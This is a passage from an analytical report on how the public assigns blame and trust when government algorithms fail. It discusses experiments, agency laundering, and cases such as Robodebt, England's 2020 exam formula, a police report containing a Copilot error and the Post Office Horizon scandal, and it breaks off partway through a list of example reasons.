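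Their evidence supports that conclusion only weakly. They tested each kind of delegation separately, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. The two advantages differ by 4.43 − 0.97 = 3.46 units. The published averages and p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 units for this difference, so chance could easily have produced it. The machine's users also received 3.22 units more after a success. That was not significant either, but it is close to their advantage after a failure. Perhaps participants approved of using the machine whatever the outcome.

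Participants made little use of the machine to avoid blame. About 56% delegated to it, compared with 46% who delegated to a person, and the difference could be due to chance. People mainly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which benefited the stranger.

If the effect is real, it need not conflict with the judge experiment. Feier and colleagues' decision-makers held no office, and nobody expected them to solve the puzzle personally, so handing it to an equally good algorithm was reasonable. A judge or a caseworker has a duty to consider the case, and delegating that duty can look like a fault in itself. The harm was also much smaller in the laboratory, where strangers lost a small bonus, than in the story, where a pedestrian died. The judge experiment is a better guide to blame for public officials because it is larger and its central character is a public official.

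### When an outside company built the system

A negligent developer can reduce the blame that falls on the person using a system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a harm involving a human user and an AI. They gave the user lower ratings when the scenario also included a developer who had neglected safety tests or ignored their results, at least when the AI was moderately independent. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People seem to have compared the humans with each other and judged the AI separately. The public might therefore blame a caseworker less if it learned that a supplier had sold the city untested software.

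In a Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that respondents held a public body more responsible for discrimination by an algorithm it had developed itself than by one developed outside. The same experiment found no less responsibility for an algorithm's discrimination than for a human's. The difference between in-house and outside algorithms makes sense if people consider both duty and cause. A public body has the same duty to its citizens whoever writes the code, but when its own staff write the code, it has also created the fault.

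Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore leave a gap in accountability. A public body that buys its software has usually written the specification, chosen the supplier and decided how to use the results. It may also be less able to find a fault, because its staff do not know how the software works. If citizens hold it less responsible when it outsources, it has a reason to do so even though it will understand the system less. That responsibility may not shift to the supplier. In Michigan, the contractors' settlement left their share of the fault undecided.

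Political scientists studied this question for ordinary services before anyone asked it about algorithms. James and colleagues (2016) told English citizens about poorly maintained streets and varied what they were told about who managed the work. Naming a private contractor did not reduce blame of local politicians, which goes against the common theory that politicians contract services out partly to escape blame. People did blame politicians less when managers inside the council ran the service than when the politicians ran it themselves.

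*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in Hong Kong, South Korea and a Western setting like the original's. This time, contracting out to a private company reduced blame of politicians. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected given cultural differences. The replication is much larger than the original, so its result probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement between the two suggests that contracting out gives politicians only modest protection, which depends on the setting.

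Street maintenance is also an imperfect comparison for software. A street contractor takes over the whole job and residents can see its trucks, whereas a software supplier usually stays out of sight while the city sends the letters, takes the money and answers the phone. Anna would have no reason to blame a company she had never heard of. The Dutch result is more relevant because it concerns algorithms, but it too depends on respondents knowing who built the system. The supplier could draw blame away from the city only if someone told the public about it.

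### Mayors, managers and front-line staff

People tend to hold those who run a service more responsible than the politicians above them. In Albrecht and colleagues' German experiment on street cleaning, respondents held the cleaning unit more responsible than the mayor, and bad news widened the gap from 0.42 to 0.54 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers also describe two earlier experiments with a similar pattern. In one, people blamed city departments and contractors more often than "the city" itself. In the other, they held an agency most responsible for a failure, its parent ministry less so and the minister least.

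These findings favour politicians, but respondents who blamed the unit did not excuse the mayor. Among people who read that satisfaction had fallen, those who held the unit one point more responsible were 0.63 points more willing to hold it to account and 0.15 points more willing to hold the mayor to account. For those who held the mayor one point more responsible, the figures were 0.60 for the mayor and 0.16 for the unit. Some people may just give everyone high ratings, so this does not prove that blaming one causes people to blame the other. But it counts against the idea that a mayor can escape blame simply by directing attention to the unit.

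Perceived responsibility also mattered more for punishment than for reward. Together with respondents' backgrounds and attitudes, it explained 54% of the variation in how strongly they wanted to hold the unit to account for a decline, but only 28% in how strongly they wanted to reward it for an improvement. For the mayor, the figures were 44% and 23%. Convincing people that a unit is in charge therefore increases its risk of punishment more than its chance of reward.

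Malhotra and Kuo studied a real disaster, in which people already had political loyalties, whereas dirty streets are a minor failure and the mayor had no party. They asked Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and others saw both.

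Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposing party, while job titles led them to make what Malhotra and Kuo call more principled judgements, based on each official's duties. Because respondents had to rank the officials, the study shows whom they blamed most, but not whether they blamed anyone less in total. Even so, it suggests that the public can assign blame sensibly if it knows who was responsible for what. That information is especially scarce when software fails. A news report may name the minister and the minister's party but not the official who approved the decision rules.

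The public may still want front-line staff to explain a decision, whoever is most at fault. In their 2025 experiment on accountability, Wang and colleagues asked 978 people in China to imagine that a private company's AI system was calculating their welfare payment and that staff at the social security office would confirm it. The researchers varied who had to explain the decision (the AI system, its developers or the staff operating it) and who would supervise them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine versions and rated how much they trusted and accepted each arrangement, and how fair they thought it was.

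Participants rated arrangements highest when the staff operating the system had to explain it, and lowest when the AI system did. They preferred citizens as supervisors to political leaders or experts, although the researchers had expected experts to rate highest. The researchers suggest that people in China see experts as close to the government, so this preference may not hold elsewhere. The differences were small, with a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations between operators and developers, for example. Nothing had gone wrong in the story, so participants were choosing who should answer questions, and might have chosen differently if asked whom to punish.

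Their preference for operators is reasonable, because operators have a public duty and citizens can reach them. But it would be hard on Anna's caseworker, whose screen showed only "stop payment". Holding her responsible for the system would create the moral crumple zone that Elish described, unless she could see the reasons for each output and change the output itself.

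## How do officials and suppliers try to shift blame, and does it work?

Officials can prepare for blame before a system fails, as well as respond to it afterwards. The political scientist Christopher Hood divides blame avoidance into three types of strategy, and *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) applies them to two failures of British school exams. Presentational strategies are attempts to change how people see a failure, through excuses, spin or counter-attack. Agency strategies place formal responsibility elsewhere, for example by delegating a task to another body. Policy strategies use procedures that leave officials little discretion, so that critics have no personal judgement to attack. Agency and policy strategies deflect blame only if they are in place before the failure.

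Software can serve all three. Suppose Anna's city expects complaints about disability benefits. It can buy software under a contract that makes the supplier responsible for accuracy, and it can tell caseworkers to follow every output. When Anna loses her benefit, the director can point to the contract, the caseworker can point to the instruction, and the press office can call it a "system error". The supplier can reply that it only provides a tool and the city makes the decisions, much as SCHUFA said that it only provided credit scores and lenders made the decisions.

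These arrangements don't prove that anyone wanted to avoid blame. A city may buy software because it is cheap, and impose fixed rules to treat residents equally. In *The Blame Game*, a review of Hood's 2010 book of the same name, Boerbaitz points out that such motives are very hard to establish. Hood thinks officials can have both kinds of motive at once. A director who hands decisions to an advisory board may deflect blame and also get better decisions.

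### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a harmful form of delegation that they call "agency laundering". An organisation can hide its own choice behind a process it has set up, much as money launderers hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with legal income. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears colleagues' anger. The head gives the decision to a committee of people who also want to abolish the subject, then tells those who object that the committee decided.

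Under their definition, an organisation launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of decisions
2. it gives something else, such as a committee or software, a part in causing what happens there
3. it presents that thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself
5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for events it is responsible for

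The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the head of department sets up the committee because they sincerely believe in shared decision-making, they only have to explain why the committee exists.

Rubel and colleagues test the definition on the public schools of Houston, Texas, which used a scoring system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The school district was responsible for dismissals (condition 1), used the scores in making them (2) and defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress (3). Rubel and colleagues argue that this defence hid the district's choice to dismiss teachers for something largely outside the teachers' control (4). Pupils' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores.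 The district told dismissed teachers they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish (5). Teachers also could not check their scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them.

The fourth condition is the hardest to accept here. Houston was open about choosing EVAAS and about the fact that low scores could cost teachers their jobs. Arguably, its fault was giving a bad reason openly rather than hiding a choice. The distinction made little difference to the teachers, since anyone who asked why they had lost their job got a number that nobody could practically check.

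The car-hire company Uber gives a clearer contrast. Its app reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings target. Rubel and colleagues don't consider this laundering, because Uber openly describes it as an incentive to keep driving. The app also predicts when fares will rise, which can attract so many drivers that fares stay normal. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of the higher fares that "the market is setting the price", but Uber had designed the pricing system and encouraged the drivers to come.

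### Robodebt's "counter narrative"

Hood and colleagues expected officials under attack to deny first that there was a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when they had no alternative. The ministers behind Robodebt denied for a long time that there was a problem. When critics attacked the scheme around the end of 2016, ministers praised the technology instead of blaming it.

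In *The other cost of Robodebt*, Flew quotes the Royal Commission's account of this campaign. Under Alan Tudge, then the minister in charge of Centrelink, the government used "friendly media", including The Australian newspaper, radio station 2GB and television programme A Current Affair, to spread a "counter narrative" that "cutting-edge technology" was helping it crack down on welfare cheats. In December 2016 Tudge told viewers of A Current Affair, "We'll find you, we'll track you down", and warned that people who owed money might go to prison.

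The campaign also singled out recipients who complained. After Andie Fox criticised Centrelink in a newspaper article in February 2017, the department gave a journalist details of her case, which he published. The Royal Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected that finding.

Robodebt continued until November 2019. The campaign may have helped keep the scheme going, but so did officials who misled the Ombudsman, and their effects cannot be measured separately. At best, the campaign gave ministers more time while the scheme created more false debts, and the campaign itself later became another reason to criticise them.

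### Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm"

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical formula to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the formula then gave out grades in rank order, based mainly on the school's results in earlier years. An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore miss a top grade.

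On 13 August the formula lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" that day. Four days later, after protests, the government gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher. On 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their results had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm".

The formula did what its designers built it to do, whereas "mutant" suggests software that had changed in ways nobody intended. In March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had formally directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Ofqual chose the method and deserves some of the blame for its effects on individual pupils, but ministers set the aim.

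Johnson's remark fits the first four conditions for agency laundering better than Houston's scores do. His government was responsible for replacing the exams, let a formula largely determine the grades, vouched for the results, and then described the formula in a way that hid the government's own instructions. The remark fits the fifth condition less clearly, because Williamson had apologised and had to answer questions in Parliament.

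Two officials lost their posts before any minister did. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. On the day of the remark, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership there. Williamson remained education secretary until September 2021. This order would fit if blaming the formula and the officials protected Williamson, but Johnson may have kept him for other reasons.

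### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. In a written report to the group, the force also referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

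On 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. An official who expects criticism for using AI has a reason to hide its part in an error instead of exaggerating it.

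The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs. The use of Copilot appeared to have been unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence on 6 January. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

The invented match appeared in a report written for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the safety advisory group had decided on the ban, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of police to the home secretary. These dates do not support the claim in Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle* that the match had helped justify the ban, although the group did use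 the report to reconsider its decision.

Other AI output may have contributed earlier. The Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. Cooke found that the force's briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but he thought its commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

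Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. For example, the force wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told Cooke that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. The force also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, while Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Cooke concluded, and the MPs agreed, that the force had overstated the fans' part in the disorder because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

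One police interviewee called the invented match "an AI hallucination". That accurately explains one false sentence, but it doesn't explain the ban well, and it doesn't explain at all why nobody took the few minutes needed to check the sentence.

Officials also used the division of responsibility between the police and the council to deflect blame. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote to MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". The decision did formally belong to the council's group, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the police had been the main driver of the ban. It also thought Foster had put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account.

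After Cooke's letter, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Journal's *UK's West Midlands Police admits ‘mistakes made’ over Maccabi Tel Aviv*. Guildford had left his job by the time the MPs published their report in February. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating him, three other officers and a staff member.

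### Does shifting blame work?

Hood and colleagues tried to measure whether ministers' responses to two exam failures reduced criticism the next day. In Scotland in 2000, missing or incomplete data affected 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards faced accusations of moving grade boundaries to hold down results, and a review raised the overall grades of 1,945 candidates. For each case, the researchers scored each day's coverage in six newspapers over about 100 days, based on the number of stories and how much blame they contained. They then tested whether the score the day after a minister's response differed from what the previous days' coverage would predict.

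Seven of the twelve responses tested in England made a significant difference, but none of those tested in Scotland did. The table shows some of the responses by Estelle Morris, the education secretary, and when she made each one, in days from the publication of results.

| Day | Morris's response | Change in next day's blame score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +28.7 |
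| 36 | Denied interfering and refused to reissue grades, but ordered some re-marking | +34.1 |
| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38.0 |
| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the exam regulator, with some remedial action | −43.8 |
| 45 | Sacked the head of the regulator and promised regrading | Not significant |
| 46 | Attacked his complaints about her | −27.7 |
| 51 | Blamed the regulator and denied responsibility | Not significant |
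| 63 | Promised a remedy again, with money for universities | −15.9 |
| 71 | Resigned and accepted responsibility | Not significant |

Criticism fell after Morris blamed the regulator on day 39, when she also offered remedial action, but not after she did so on day 51, when she offered none. Four of the five significant falls followed responses that included an apology or an attempt to put things right, and the other followed the counter-attack on day 46. This suggests that repairing the damage calms criticism more reliably than naming a culprit. But each estimate depends on a single day, and a big unrelated news story could have produced the same fall. Newspaper coverage is also an imperfect measure of whom the public blames.

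Delegation didn't protect Morris either. England had more separate exam bodies than Scotland for a minister to blame, yet she resigned, while the Scottish education minister only moved to another post. After Morris sacked the regulator's head, William Stubbs, he denied responsibility and accused her of interfering, which started another round of criticism. The people who specified, built or warned about a piece of software can also speak publicly, often with documents to support them, so blaming the software may be less safe than it looks.

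In survey experiments, politicians often get better ratings if they explain a controversial action, but the benefit disappears when someone else offers a competing explanation. An official who blames a computer might therefore gain some sympathy, then lose it if a journalist finds the instructions given to the programmers. Feier and colleagues describe how Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in fares after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017. The explanation did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

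The experiments on judges, delegation to machines and contracting out are less direct evidence, because they varied who did the work and not what anyone said afterwards. They too suggest at most modest protection from blame. Blaming a computer looks like a weak defence once the facts are public. It probably helps officials most before then, a period that can last for years.

### When the software really is at fault

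Officials and suppliers sometimes blame software because it did cause the harm, so blaming a computer is not always an excuse. They can also try to avoid blame by denying that the software was at fault, as the Post Office did in Britain. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, based on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Many of them said the computer was wrong. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, but in 2019 a High Court judge found that its bugs could create false shortfalls.

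A software fault can also be just one of several causes. Hood and colleagues trace Scotland's missing exam results to the interaction of a new computer system, a new qualification and the merger of two exam boards. A minister who mentioned only the computer system would have told the truth but left out the other two causes.

The records of a failure are better evidence than guesses about motive. The specification shows whether the software did what its owner asked. Horizon's bugs were real faults, but the exam formula and Robodebt's averaging carried out policies that people had chosen. Complaints and internal warnings show when officials learned of a fault, after which they are responsible for leaving it in place. A random fault would also be unlikely to keep producing errors that support the conclusion an organisation already favoured, as most of the errors about the Maccabi fans did. A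 changing story is weaker evidence because honest people also correct their accounts as they learn more.

Suppose Anna's city announces that a supplier's error stopped her benefit. This is a fair explanation if the logs show that the supplier changed the software on Monday without telling anyone, and that the city noticed on Wednesday, switched the software off and repaid everyone by Friday. But the city is evading blame if the contract shows that it had asked for loans to count as income, or if its inbox holds three months of unanswered complaints.

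## What happens to public trust after a failure, and what restores it?

Even if Anna's city switches off the faulty software and repays everyone by Friday, residents may still expect the next system to fail. People in other cities may also become warier of their own benefits software, although it had nothing to do with Anna's case. Trust depends on how people expect an institution to act in the future, so settling blame for past harm may not restore it. An agency can answer fully for a failure and remain distrusted, and people can quietly stop applying for benefits even when a minister escapes blame.

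### When one algorithm's failure counts against another

The clearest evidence that distrust spreads comes from *Algorithmic Transference* by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. People generalised one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised one person's failure to other people.

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

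| Failure in the story | Participants | Expected errors by another algorithm | Expected errors by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care cut in Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefits miscalculated in Britain | 300, representative of the US by sex, age and ethnicity | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusation in Michigan | 202 with training or jobs in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits miscalculated in Michigan | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

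The differences are moderate, between 0.34 and 0.55 standard deviations, and technical knowledge did not remove them. They also appeared in the third group, whose members worked or had trained in technology. In the fourth group, the effect did not depend on people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. The story about the false accusation came from MiDAS and described a couple who lost their tax refunds three years in a row.

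Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists first observed between human groups. Participants in the fourth study rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected errors. But they rated similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

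A further experiment with 403 people avoids that problem. The researchers told some participants that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. These participants expected 4.64 errors from another algorithm, compared with 5.28 among those not told this, and close to the 4.45 expected from another person. A general dislike of algorithms cannot easily explain the reduction, because both groups were judging an algorithm.

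People are sometimes right to treat algorithms as alike, because a supplier can sell the same platform to several states. If Kentucky has bought Arkansas's software, its residents have good reason to worry about what happened to Tammy Dobbs. Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or hire different companies. But a government can honestly use this kind of information to reassure people only if its system really is different.

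The comparison with one person may also seem unfair, since people can easily dismiss a single bad official as an exception. To test whether people generalise more from an organisation, the researchers gave 299 participants a story in which an algorithm, a person or a brand miscalculated unemployment benefits. Expected errors were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants evidently did not take one company's failure as a sign that its competitors would fail too. Most participants assumed that humans had made the brand's decisions.

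A larger weakness is that every participant in these experiments read about a failure. Without a group that read about a system working normally, nobody can tell how much the bad news changed people's expectations and how much they already distrusted algorithms. The experiment on contractors suggests that the news mattered, because telling people the algorithms were different reduced the gap between algorithm and person from 0.89 points to 0.19.

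### Human oversight and the willingness to apply

Longoni and colleagues also tested whether having a person make the final decision would stop distrust from spreading. They told 304 people about a failure in Michigan's disability benefits, then asked about a system in Ohio. After an algorithm had failed in Michigan, expected errors in Ohio averaged 5.39 if another algorithm would decide alone and 4.30 if a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. The 4.30 average was not significantly different from the 4.60 among people who had read about a human failure and were judging another human.

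The human decision-maker was in Ohio's system, not in Michigan's, which had failed. The result therefore suggests that a government can reassure people about a new system by promising that a person will decide, but it does not show that a human decision-maker in Michigan would have protected trust there after the failure. Such a promise can also reassure people wrongly, as it would have in Michigan, where investigators followed the same decision rules as MiDAS.

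Distrust could do practical harm if it stops people from claiming what they are owed. In three more studies, participants read about a failure and then rated whether they would apply for a service in their own state if they needed it, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). In some versions their state also used an algorithm, and in others it used a person.

| Service | Participants | Reluctance after an algorithm's failure | Reluctance after a person's failure |
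|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299, representative of the US | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

People were less willing to apply in all three cases when algorithms were involved, but the expectation of further errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of the difference. Some of the rest may come from reluctance to have an algorithm handle one's claim at all, which might exist even without a failure. For disability benefits, both averages were on the willing side of the scale's midpoint, so the typical participant would still have applied.

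The participants, most of whom were paid 35 cents to answer an online survey, were only stating their intentions. A parent who can't pay the rent is less free to give up benefits than a survey participant imagining the situation. The studies suggest that a scandal could plausibly lead people to give up their benefits, but they can't be used to predict how many would.

In the study closest to institutional trust, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person used by a Pennsylvania police department had failed to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a Rhode Island police department that used an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person, by far the largest difference in the series. But the question tied trust to the use of the algorithm, so participants might have trusted the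 same department much more to investigate a burglary.

### Dutch trust during and after the childcare-benefits scandal

If failures damage trust this easily, a national scandal might lower trust in national surveys. Dutch trust in politicians is indeed very low. In 2025, 21% of people aged 15 and over trusted politicians and 25% trusted the lower house of parliament, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. Trust was much higher in civil servants (47%) and local government (54%).

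The low quarterly figures in Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* are hard to attribute to the childcare-benefits scandal because of their timing relative to the main events.

| Quarter | Event | Trust in politicians | Trust in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Junior minister Menno Snel resigns | 28% | 38% |
| Early 2020 | Just before the pandemic | 32% | 44% |
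| Spring 2020 | First months of the pandemic | 44% | 58% |
| Late 2020 | MPs publish *Ongekend onrecht* in December | 43% | 58% |
| Early 2021 | The cabinet resigns, then wins the election | 40% | 53% |
| Spring 2021 | Parliament censures Rutte over the coalition talks | 33% | 41% |
| Late 2022 | Most pandemic restrictions have ended | 21% | 25% |

In the quarter when the Dutch cabinet resigned, more people trusted parliament than before the pandemic. Trust fell most steeply in the following quarter, after Rutte's false denial about Pieter Omtzigt. That denial may have reduced trust more than the report on what the state had done to parents. But the pandemic had raised trust by 14 points in a few months, so trust may also have fallen because people were tiring of the restrictions.

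Other evidence supports the pandemic explanation. On a different measure, trust in the Dutch government fell from 69% at the start of the pandemic to 29% a year and a half later, as discontent over coronavirus policy grew. The decline was about the same among people with and without a migration background. If the scandal had been the main cause, trust might have fallen more among people with a migration background, because the scandal hit migrant families especially hard. This is only suggestive, since the scandal could have angered everyone equally.

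Between 2022 and 2025, trust in civil servants rose from 42.5% to 47.1% and trust in local government rose from 50.7% to 54.5%, while trust in parliament fell from 30.4% to 24.6%. The rise for civil servants is surprising if people blame the tax officials who pursued the parents. The public may hold politicians responsible for the scandal instead, but two cabinets also collapsed over other matters in those years, which could explain the fall in trust in parliament. The survey question covers civil servants in general, so it doesn't measure trust in the tax authority.

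The courts seem to have lost little general trust. In 2022, the year after the Council of State apologised for its part, 77% of people trusted the judiciary, up slightly from a decade earlier. Many of them may not have known that judges had upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

National surveys can also miss a complete loss of trust among the victims. The roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims are about 0.3% of the Dutch population aged 15 and over. If all of them had trusted civil servants before the scandal and none did afterwards, the national figure would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Any larger fall would have to come from relatives, neighbours and people who followed the story in the news.

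### Centrelink after Robodebt

An Australian survey measures trust in individual agencies, which should make the effect of a scandal easier to find. In 2023, Government News reported that trust in Centrelink, the benefits service that sent the Robodebt letters, was 63%, the lowest of the services covered. The electoral commission had the highest, at 91%. The responses dated from 2022 and 2023, when the Royal Commission was hearing evidence about Robodebt.

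Centrelink's rating might have been low even without Robodebt, although Robodebt is an obvious explanation. The other services near the bottom were child support, disability insurance and the employment department. These agencies judge people's claims or make demands on them, which is likely to cause more resentment than running an election. Satisfaction followed the same pattern in 2025. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025), 65% of users were satisfied with Centrelink, 56% with disability insurance and 55% with child support, compared with 84% for the foreign affairs department, which issues passports.

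The survey cannot show how Robodebt affected public trust, because it began in March 2019, when Robodebt had already been running for almost four years. It also covers only agencies that the respondent has recently used. A student who received a false debt in 2017 and never dealt with Centrelink again would not be asked about Centrelink.

Centrelink's reputation has since improved. In the 2025 report, it was one of five agencies for which trust, satisfaction or both rose by more than five percentage points. Trust in public services overall rose from 58% to 62%, equal to its peak during the pandemic. The overall figure covers everyone surveyed, so it is not directly comparable with the 63% of Centrelink users who trusted the agency. People whose trust had grown mostly mentioned shorter waits, better online services, clearer communication and more helpful staff. One woman said Centrelink staff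 had kept giving her different information a year earlier, but she could now book a call and find what she needed online.

None of these common reasons was about the inquiry or compensation, which suggests that people judge an agency largely by their own recent dealings with it. The survey is weaker evidence about Robodebt's victims, because it asked how trust had changed over the past year and the scheme had ended long before that.

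Trust in Australia's federal government also rose, from 38% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, according to OECD figures cited by the Australian Public Service Commission. During those years, the Royal Commission exposed what ministers and officials had done. Australia also elected a new government in 2022 and came out of the pandemic, so the inquiry may have had no effect on the figure. Still, the damning account of the previous government's conduct did not prevent trust from recovering under the new one.

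### Which institution loses trust, and for how long?

Researchers need to question the same people before and after a scandal to separate its effect from everything else in the news. *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions* (van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues, 2020) reports a study that did this with 2,153 people in the Netherlands. In February 2018, European Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker had promoted his close associate Martin Selmayr twice in one day, making him the Commission's most senior official. The EU ombudsman later classified this as maladministration.

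The panel rated its trust in EU institutions in January, before the promotion, and again in March and June. In March the researchers also asked how much people knew about the appointment. The table shows average trust in the Commission on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for each person's trust in January and for differences such as age, education and news habits.

| Knowledge of the appointment | Trust in March | Trust in June |
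|---|---|---|
| Fully aware | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Somewhat aware | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Had never heard of it | 3.6 | 3.4 |

People who were fully aware of the affair trusted the Commission less than those who had never heard of it. The difference was about as large in June, when the story had largely disappeared from the newspapers, although the researchers had expected it to fade. Having only vaguely heard of the affair made no significant difference. Full awareness did not significantly reduce trust in the European Parliament or the Dutch parliament, so people seem to have distinguished the institution at fault from the others.

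People chose whether to follow the story, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Those who never missed a popular satirical programme were much more likely to know about Selmayr, and they may have heard other unflattering things about Brussels. The effect was small, at most about 0.2 standard deviations, but the affair was a technical dispute about a promotion, and no member of the public lost money. A scandal with thousands of victims could do more damage, and three months is too short to tell how long the damage would last.

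Dutch people in this study did not hold the Commission's conduct against another EU institution, while Longoni and colleagues' participants held one state's algorithm against another state's. The two results are compatible if people distrust whatever they think caused the failure. Juncker's conduct gave them little reason to distrust the European Parliament, but a bad algorithm in Arkansas may seem a good reason to distrust one in Kentucky. On this view, Anna's case would damage trust in her city's benefits office and in benefits software elsewhere, but would have little effect on her neighbours' trust in the city library. Neither study tested that combination.

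### Trust can fall without a failure

Some distrust comes from the feeling that nobody could stop the software if it went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats the use of AI as a kind of delegation, like a voter handing power to a politician or a minister handing a task to an agency. Delegation is risky if the person who delegates cannot understand the decisions, challenge them or take the power back. The researchers ran a preregistered survey experiment about AI in taxation, welfare and law enforcement to test how citizens respond to these risks.

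When the descriptions emphasised efficiency, people trusted the institution more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions emphasised the risks of delegation, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The researchers warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency hide a growing dependence on systems that people can no longer properly check or reverse.

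Trust based on speed and low cost may therefore be fragile. A city might introduce benefits software, pay most people sooner and see its approval rise. A case like Anna's could then show residents that caseworkers cannot explain the decisions and that the city has no staff left who can make them without the software. The city could repay Anna in full and still have both problems. But the experiment measured immediate reactions to descriptions, so it doesn't show how people who had benefited from such a system for years would respond.

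### Giving people reasons

One remedy is to tell people why the system decided as it did. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about public authorities deciding three requests: an Afghan asylum seeker's to move to another city to be near his sister, a mother's for a bilingual nursery place for her daughter, and a graduate's for admission to a master's degree in psychology. Some participants read that officials made the decisions, and others read that the process was automated.

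The researchers also varied the reasons. Applied to Anna's disability benefit, with invented details, the five versions would look like this:

- no reason: the city has stopped your benefit
- an empty reason: the city has stopped your benefit under the applicable regulations
- a general rule: the benefit is for people with a monthly income below €1,200
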